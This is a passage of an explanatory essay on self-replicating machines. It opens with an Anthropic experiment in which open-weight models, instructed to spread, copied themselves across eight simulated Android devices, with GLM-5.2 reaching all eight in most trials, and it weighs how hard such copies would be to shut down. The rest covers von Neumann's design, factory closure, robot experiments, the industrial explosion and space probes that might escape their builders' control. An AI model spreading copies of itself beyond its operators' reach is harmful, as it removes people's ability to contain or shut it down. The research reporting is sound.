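The experiment that drew the most attention used eight cloud machines set up to behave like Android devices. The researchers started a program on one machine and told it to spread to the others and set up a working model on each. Of the open-weight models they tested, only GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed the whole process. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Smaller models could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to combine them.

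The test was easy in two ways. The target machines didn't require a login, so Zhou and Freeman describe the result as an upper bound on success in the real world. The model directing the process also ran on a separate server, because the simulated devices were too small for it. The copies still depended on that server, which somebody could turn off, so this wasn't full self-replication by the Fudan definition.

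Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the operating system Rocky Linux, wrote that the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still didn't support its headline. He pointed out that Anthropic's testing software had launched the programs and that the programs had instructions to spread. He is right that the experiment gives no evidence of unprompted copying. Anthropic itself says it hasn't shown a fully autonomous system spreading across real household devices, according to Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns*.

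If small models couldn't finish the process when the test required no login, they would probably do worse on secured machines. GLM-5.2's success is harder to interpret because the test left out much of what would normally stop it.

Other experts disagreed about how worried to be. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration", according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). Anthropic does have a commercial interest in warning about models that anyone can download, because it sells access to models whose weights it keeps private. Zhengxiong Li of the University of Colorado Denver was more concerned, because a worm that can improvise on unfamiliar devices might be hard to contain.

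Badly protected devices are plentiful. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* mentions Kimwolf, a network of hijacked Android devices that had grown to more than 1.8 million by 2025. This is one reason to agree with Bonifacic's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (2026), which describes the threat as "less novel than it seems".

Zhou and Freeman expect an AI replicator to spread slowly, taking days to double. If the number of infected devices doubled every three days and nobody removed any, one infected device could become 1.8 million in about two months. At the Slammer worm's early rate, this would have taken about three minutes if there had been enough vulnerable computers. Owners and security companies would therefore have much more time to react to an AI replicator, though they would have to clean up many devices.

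The "months away" in Anthropic's warning comes from extending a trend. The researchers roughly estimate that if small models keep improving at their historical rate, one should match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. Such a model might be able to direct the copying from the devices themselves, so the objection about the separate server would no longer apply. It would still have to get into machines that require a login, and its copies would have to last long enough to replace the ones that people unplug.

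## How a machine could build physical copies of itself

A program can spread only to computers that somebody has already built. To multiply without people, machines would also have to build computers, along with the robots, power stations and factories needed to produce them.

Many people used to think a machine could not copy itself, even in principle. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, the report of a NASA summer study, collects the usual objections (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982). One is that a machine can make only things simpler than itself, since an assembly line can make cars but no number of cars could make an assembly line. Another is that a machine would need a description of itself to make a copy, and because the description is part of the machine, it would have to contain a description of the description, and so on forever. The mathematician John von Neumann answered both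 objections in the late 1940s.

### Von Neumann's design

Von Neumann imagined a machine surrounded by an endless supply of spare parts. It has four components:

- a constructor, which can build any machine from those parts if it has a written description of that machine;
- a copier, which duplicates any description without acting on it;
- a controller, which runs the other two in the right order;
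- a tape with a description of the constructor, the copier and the controller.

The machine reproduces in three steps:

1. The controller feeds the description to the constructor. The constructor picks up parts one at a time, throws back the wrong ones and joins the right ones together. This produces a new constructor, copier and controller, with a blank tape.
2. The controller feeds the same description to the copier, which writes it onto the blank tape.
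3. The controller switches the new machine on.

The machine uses the description twice. The constructor follows it as instructions, while the copier duplicates it as a string of marks, as a photocopier can copy a cookery book without making any of the dishes.

This avoids the infinite regress. Suppose it takes 1,000 pages to describe the constructor, copier and controller. If those pages also had to describe themselves, they would need extra pages, which would also need describing, and so on without end. Von Neumann's tape describes only the three parts, not itself. The copier duplicates the 1,000 pages directly for the new machine, so they don't need to be described.

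The constructor can build anything its parts allow, including another constructor as complicated as itself, so the objection about cars and assembly lines also fails.

Living cells reproduce in a similar way. A cell reads its DNA as instructions for making proteins, which do most of its work. Before the cell divides, other machinery copies the DNA without interpreting it. Von Neumann's design also has a form of heredity, because an error on the tape passes to every later generation, while a dent in the constructor does not. He presented the design in 1948, five years before James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA.

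None of this requires intelligence. The machine follows its tape without understanding what it is making, and would do the same with a tape that described something else. Freitas and Gilbreath compare this to a virus, which has no constructor of its own. The virus puts its description into a cell, and the cell builds viruses until it bursts.

Von Neumann's machine among the spare parts was only a sketch, so to get a proof he followed the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's suggestion and moved the problem to an endless grid of squares. Each square is in one of 29 states, and its next state depends on its own state and those of its four neighbours. Von Neumann designed a pattern that reads a tape, extends an arm into an empty region and builds another pattern there, which can be a copy of itself. He died in 1957 before finishing the work, and Arthur Burks completed it for publication in 1966.

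The proof shows that self-copying is logically possible. It leaves open whether anyone could build such a machine, because squares on a grid, unlike physical parts, need no materials or energy and never wear out.

### How much of itself a machine can make

A machine can easily copy itself if someone else makes most of the copy. In an extreme case that Freitas and Gilbreath describe, a robot only has to insert a fuse into another robot that is otherwise complete. Even von Neumann's machine is supplied with ready-made parts.

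Engineers therefore assess a machine's closure, the share of its parts, materials, energy and information that it can supply for itself. *Are self replicating machines feasible* applies the strictest standard, under which a factory has 100% closure only if it makes every part of itself and every tool needed to make those parts.

The tools needed to make the parts can greatly lengthen the list of parts. Suppose a factory contains 1,000 kinds of part, and the tools for making each kind add, on average, half a new kind. That adds 500 kinds, which require another 250, and so on, for a total of 2,000. If each kind adds an average of 0.9 new kinds, the total is 10,000. If each adds an average of one or more, the list never ends.

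The list for the whole of industry must be finite, since people and their existing machines make all the machines there are. But Freitas and Zachary (1981) point out that nobody knows how small a self-sufficient set of machines could be.

### The lunar factory

In the summer of 1980, a team at the University of Santa Clara spent about ten weeks designing a factory for the Moon that could copy itself. A "seed" would land and unfold into a disc 120 metres across. Robots would melt lunar soil with focused sunlight to make a stone floor. Others would dig up soil and take it to a chemical plant, which would use acid to extract metals and other elements. A casting robot would make plaster moulds and fill them with molten aluminium. Lasers would trim the parts, and more robots would assemble them under a roof of solar cells.

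Discussions of self-replicating machines often cite three figures from this study: a seed of about 100 tonnes, about a year per copy, and closure of 90% to 96%. The first two were assumptions and the third came from other studies, so none of them is a finding of this study.

The team chose 100 tonnes partly because NASA could plausibly deliver that much, roughly the payload of four Apollo missions. It also lay between earlier estimates, which ranged from 15 tonnes for a lunar factory that could make only some of its own parts to 433 tonnes for a self-copying space probe. The team's own rough figures for each component added up to between 63 and 146 tonnes. The one-year copying time was also a trial value. Metzger and colleagues later estimated that landing as little as 12 tonnes on the Moon, over about 20 years, could start a self-expanding industry there.

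The range of 90% to 96% came from studies of space factories that weren't meant to copy themselves. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, explain that the lunar team aimed for 100% closure in materials, parts and energy, though not necessarily in information, since people on Earth might still control the factory.

The team argued that its design could plausibly reach this target, but didn't prove it. In an appendix, *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, it estimated that a proper check would take tens of thousands of hours, because somebody would have to list every screw and spring and show that the factory could make enough of each. For its plausibility argument, the team assumed that a typical part weighs 0.1 kg, so a 100-tonne seed has about a million parts. To copy them all in a year, the casting robot would have about 30 seconds to prepare the mould for each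 one.

The team calculated that a design using only 18 chemical elements would have to process 45 kg of lunar soil for each kilogram of new factory. A design using the 84 elements in the team's estimate for American industry would need 2,984 kg, because some of those elements are very rare on the Moon. In both cases, no more than 14 kg of soil would supply over 90% of the material.

Freitas and Zachary conclude that importing the last 5% to 10% from Earth may be cheaper. Engineers call these imports "vitamins" because a factory, like a body, may need small amounts of things it can't make.

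Small amounts add up when the number of factories keeps doubling. Ten doublings turn one factory into 1,024. At 100 tonnes each, the 1,023 new ones together weigh 102,300 tonnes.

| Closure by mass | Imports per new factory | Imports for 1,023 new factories |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 tonnes | 10,230 tonnes |
| 96% | 4 tonnes | 4,092 tonnes |
| 99% | 1 tonne | 1,023 tonnes |
| 100% | None | None |

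At 96% closure, self-copying requires a twenty-fifth of the freight from Earth that delivering whole factories would. But the tenth doubling alone needs 2,048 tonnes of imports, so growth would stop without further shipments.

Ten doublings would also take longer than ten years. Setting up the seed takes the first year, so Freitas and Gilbreath show 1,024 factories after 11 working years. They count these as 22 calendar years, probably because a solar-powered factory would stand idle through the Moon's two-week nights.

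The report's formula for output is also wrong. It gives 100 × log₂N tonnes a year for N factories, which is only 1,000 tonnes for 1,024 factories. The report's table gives 102,400 tonnes, which is correct if each factory produces 100 tonnes a year.

### Why chips are the hardest part

Percentages by mass understate a factory's dependence on imported computer chips, which weigh little but are the most difficult imports to replace. A 100-tonne factory with 99.9% closure would need only 100 kg of imports per copy, but if that 100 kg included all its processors, it couldn't make a working copy without them.

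The lunar team planned to make chips on site, in a plant they estimated would weigh 7 tonnes and use about 20 kilowatts. The estimate was for the technology of 1980, when the smallest features on a chip were a few thousandths of a millimetre wide. Features on today's most advanced chips are more than a hundred times smaller. Making these chips takes extremely pure silicon, many special chemicals and gases, and hundreds of steps in which a speck of dust can ruin the chip.

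The machines that print the finest chip patterns come from a single company, ASML in the Netherlands. Each has more than 100,000 parts and weighs more than the entire planned lunar seed. Thousands of suppliers contribute to them, and a factory with full closure would have to make for itself whatever it needed from those suppliers.

A replicator could use cruder electronics instead. Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada, has proposed vacuum tubes, which take fewer materials and much less precision to make than chips. But ENIAC, an early electronic computer, had about 18,000 tubes and weighed about 27 tonnes, while a modern AI chip contains tens of billions of transistors. Tubes might control a simple digger, but nobody could run a large language model on them.

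Intelligence therefore makes physical copying harder. Von Neumann's machine only has to follow a tape, but to copy itself completely, an AGI would also have to reproduce the hardware it runs on. It could avoid this by staying in one data centre and controlling simple robots by radio, much as Turing suggested for his roaming machine. The robots could then copy themselves without the most advanced chips, but there would still be only one AGI.

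### What people have built so far

Freitas and Gilbreath propose developing a self-copying machine in four stages. In the first, a robot assembles a duplicate of itself from parts that people supply, and the duplicate has to do the same. In the second, the robot also builds other useful products. In the third, it makes its own parts from metal bars and sheets, and in the fourth, it starts from ore and soil.

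Laboratory robots have done versions of the first stage. In 2005 Hod Lipson and colleagues at Cornell University demonstrated a small tower of four motorised cubes that built another tower in about two and a half minutes. People put new cubes where the robot could reach them, and each cube already contained a motor and electronics.

The RepRap project, which Adrian Bowyer started at the University of Bath in 2005, developed a cheap 3D printer that makes many of its own plastic parts. Early models could print roughly half of their parts, not counting nuts, bolts and other fasteners. Their owners had to buy the motors, electronics and metal rods, and assemble the printer by hand.

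The printed share overstates how close RepRap is to full closure, because a plastic bracket and a motor each count as one part. In von Neumann's terms, the person who assembles the printer does most of the constructor's job. Even so, thousands of these printers soon existed, because people wanted them and shared the designs. As with software, a machine can multiply without being very independent if people are willing to help.

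Xenobots are small clusters of living frog cells that can move around in a dish. In 2021 Sam Kriegman, Douglas Blackiston, Michael Levin and Josh Bongard reported that xenobots could gather loose stem cells into piles. After a few days, the larger piles became new xenobots, which could gather more cells. A computer program searched for better shapes in simulation and found that a C shape worked better than a ball. The C-shaped xenobots reproduced for up to four generations, compared with two for the balls.

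In *Biological Robots*, by Blackiston, Kriegman and colleagues, Kriegman describes the xenobot as a "self-replicating robot". Xenobots do make more xenobots, but they rely heavily on what their environment supplies. *Mind the matter* notes that they replicated when they had access to "naive" stem cells. Each of those cells already contains a full set of frog DNA and the machinery to use it, so the parent doesn't have to supply a description or build any parts. Xenobots are therefore more like the robot that inserts a fuse than like von Neumann's machine.

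In 2025 a group at Columbia University that included Lipson showed robots that grow by absorbing parts, a process the group calls "robot metabolism". The parts are motorised bars that can crawl and use magnets at their ends to join into larger shapes. One robot, a pyramid with a triangular base, picked up an extra bar and used it like a walking stick, which made it over 66% faster downhill. The robots can also replace damaged bars, but people have to make the bars.

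Ordinary factories do far more of this work than any of these experiments. Freitas and Zachary describe a plant that the Japanese company FANUC was about to open near Lake Yamanaka, where robots would make other robots with about 100 people supervising them. In 2025 two American companies, Figure and Apptronik, announced plans for their humanoid robots to help build more humanoids. These factories still rely on other companies for parts, materials and electricity, so no single factory comes close to copying itself.

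### The "industrial explosion"

The economy has much better closure than any factory in it. Freitas and Gilbreath described industrial societies as replicating systems made up of people and machines. If robots and AI systems took over all the work people do, the economy might copy itself much faster.

In *The industrial explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025), of the research organisation Forethought, expect this to happen in three stages:

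1. AI systems direct human workers. People become so much more productive that physical output could grow tenfold within a few years.
2. Robots replace the workers. With today's physical technology and AI doing all the mental work, the robots and their factories could double in number about once a year.
3. Extremely small machines build things at the scale of molecules. These could eventually double within days or weeks.

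The estimate of a year for the second stage is easier to assess than the third stage, which depends on technology that nobody has. Other writers have reached a similar figure from input-output tables, in which governments record what every industry buys from every other. According to AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, these tables imply that the physical output of a fully automated economy would double roughly every year, instead of every few decades as it does now.

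The tables matter because a factory depends on everything that supplies it. Suppose that assembling a robot takes half a year of robot work, and that mining and refining its materials takes another half-year. Robots would then need a year to double their numbers, rather than the six months required for assembly alone. Including power stations and transport would make the doubling time longer still.

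These are estimates of what is possible if nearly everything goes into growth. *The AI Industrial Explosion* describes its own results as maximum rates with current production methods. People would probably want to consume some of what the economy could reinvest, which would slow growth. An economy that could double in one year by reinvesting everything would take about 1.7 years if people consumed half of what it would otherwise invest.

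*The AI Industrial Explosion* also reports that most economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to annual growth. Much of the disagreement is about the paper's starting assumption that machines have already replaced human labour. Even a small amount of remaining human work would limit growth. If people went from doing all the work to doing only 5% of it, the same number of workers could support at most 20 times as much output, or just over four doublings. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people could be freed from the remaining tasks.

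AI Frontiers argues that AI capable of mental work could also do physical work, because the necessary machinery is relatively easy to build. This seems to be the weakest step in the argument, because robots still struggle with movements they haven't practised. Factory work is more predictable than housework, but repairing the factory, installing its pipes and digging its foundations are less predictable than the work done inside it.

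Robot production is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output had been doubling every six months. Across all kinds of robot, the average doubling time was about three years, with established products such as drones growing more slowly than new ones. Humanoid production has therefore grown faster partly because it started from almost nothing.

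Humanoid production would also soon run into a shortage of high-precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement. Epoch AI estimates that the current supply would support about 500,000 humanoids a year. At the recent growth rate, production would reach that level after five doublings, or two and a half years. Suppliers can build more gear factories, and Epoch AI expects the limit to rise.

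Chips could cause a longer delay. A new chip factory takes years to build and equip, so chip production can't double every year unless robots also speed up factory construction. If the supply of chips doubled only every three years, the number of robots could keep doubling every year only if each generation needed far fewer chips per robot than the last.

A doubling time of one year therefore looks possible for a fully automated economy that reinvests most of its output, but it isn't a good forecast of what will follow the first AGI. Even doubling every five years would be extraordinary, since the economy would be 16 times its original size after 20 years.

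An industrial explosion, in which factories could double every year, could also happen without any robot having a goal of its own or deciding to reproduce. Companies might order the new factories to make money, and governments might order them to keep up with rivals, much as Gubrud feared in 1997.

### Probes that copy themselves across the galaxy

A self-replicating space probe would travel to another star, build copies of itself from the asteroids or moons there, and send them on to more stars. Each copy would do the same, and all the probes would report what they found.

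People would have to build only the first self-copying probe. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, and 37 doublings of a single probe would produce about 137 billion probes. Freitas and Gilbreath cite a calculation that copying becomes the more economical way to explore anything farther than about 100 light-years from home. They say probes traveling at a tenth of the speed of light could explore the entire galaxy in about a million years, which is roughly how long it would take to cross its 100,000 light-years at that speed. Even if every round of copying took 500 years, all 37 rounds would add less than 20,000 years.

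Such a probe would need almost complete closure. A supply ship travelling at the same speed would take 100 years to reach a star ten light-years away, so the probe couldn't wait for vitamins. It would have to make its own chips from whatever materials it found, in a place its designers had never seen. That would probably take a good deal of general intelligence, which von Neumann's machine didn't need because its parts were supplied ready-made.

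In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler used these probes to argue that humans are the only intelligent beings in the galaxy. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A civilisation advanced enough to communicate between stars would eventually be able to build a self-replicating probe.
2. It would have good reasons to launch one, because a single probe could explore or colonise the whole galaxy cheaply.
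3. The probes would reach every star within about 300 million years, which is short compared with the galaxy's age of more than ten billion years.
4. If such a civilisation had arisen long enough ago, its probes would already be in the solar system.
5. We don't see any, so there has probably never been such a civilisation.

Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983 that a sensible civilisation wouldn't build self-copying probes, because it couldn't be sure of stopping them. A probe that kept copying itself would eventually turn whole planets and stars into more probes. Any civilisation that discovered one would have a strong reason to destroy it.

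They were worried because the probes could keep doubling after the exploring was finished. If each probe weighed 433 tonnes, like the design from the earlier study, 37 doublings would produce enough for every star to have one. After about 118 doublings, the probes would weigh as much as all the stars put together, though they would run out of material they could reach and use long before then.

Tipler's defenders can answer that the designers would include a rule to stop. A probe could check whether another one had already arrived and, if so, make no copies. But every one of billions of copies would have to keep the rule. If one copy in a billion lost it, more than 100 of 137 billion probes would be faulty, and those would go on multiplying while the others stopped. Better error checking could make this extremely unlikely. For example, a probe might carry several sets of instructions and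 build nothing unless they all matched.

Sagan and Newman's reply depends on every civilisation being careful. If there had been thousands, a single reckless one could have filled the galaxy with probes. Their argument works better if civilisations are rare, or if cautious ones hunt down the probes that reckless ones release.

But Tipler may be wrong that there are no probes in the solar system. Astronomers would probably notice machines taking the planets apart, but they could easily miss a quiet object the size of a house among the asteroids. His argument is therefore better evidence against probes that multiply without limit than against probes that make a few copies and then sit still. Freitas and Gilbreath suggest that any alien machine still working in the solar system would most likely be able to replicate, since it could have replaced itself as it wore out.

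The builders might also be able to stop the probes by radio. A radio message travels ten times as fast as a probe moving at a tenth of the speed of light, so an order to stop sent 1,000 years after launch would reach the most distant probes about 111 years later. The order would work only if the probes could still receive it and still followed instructions.
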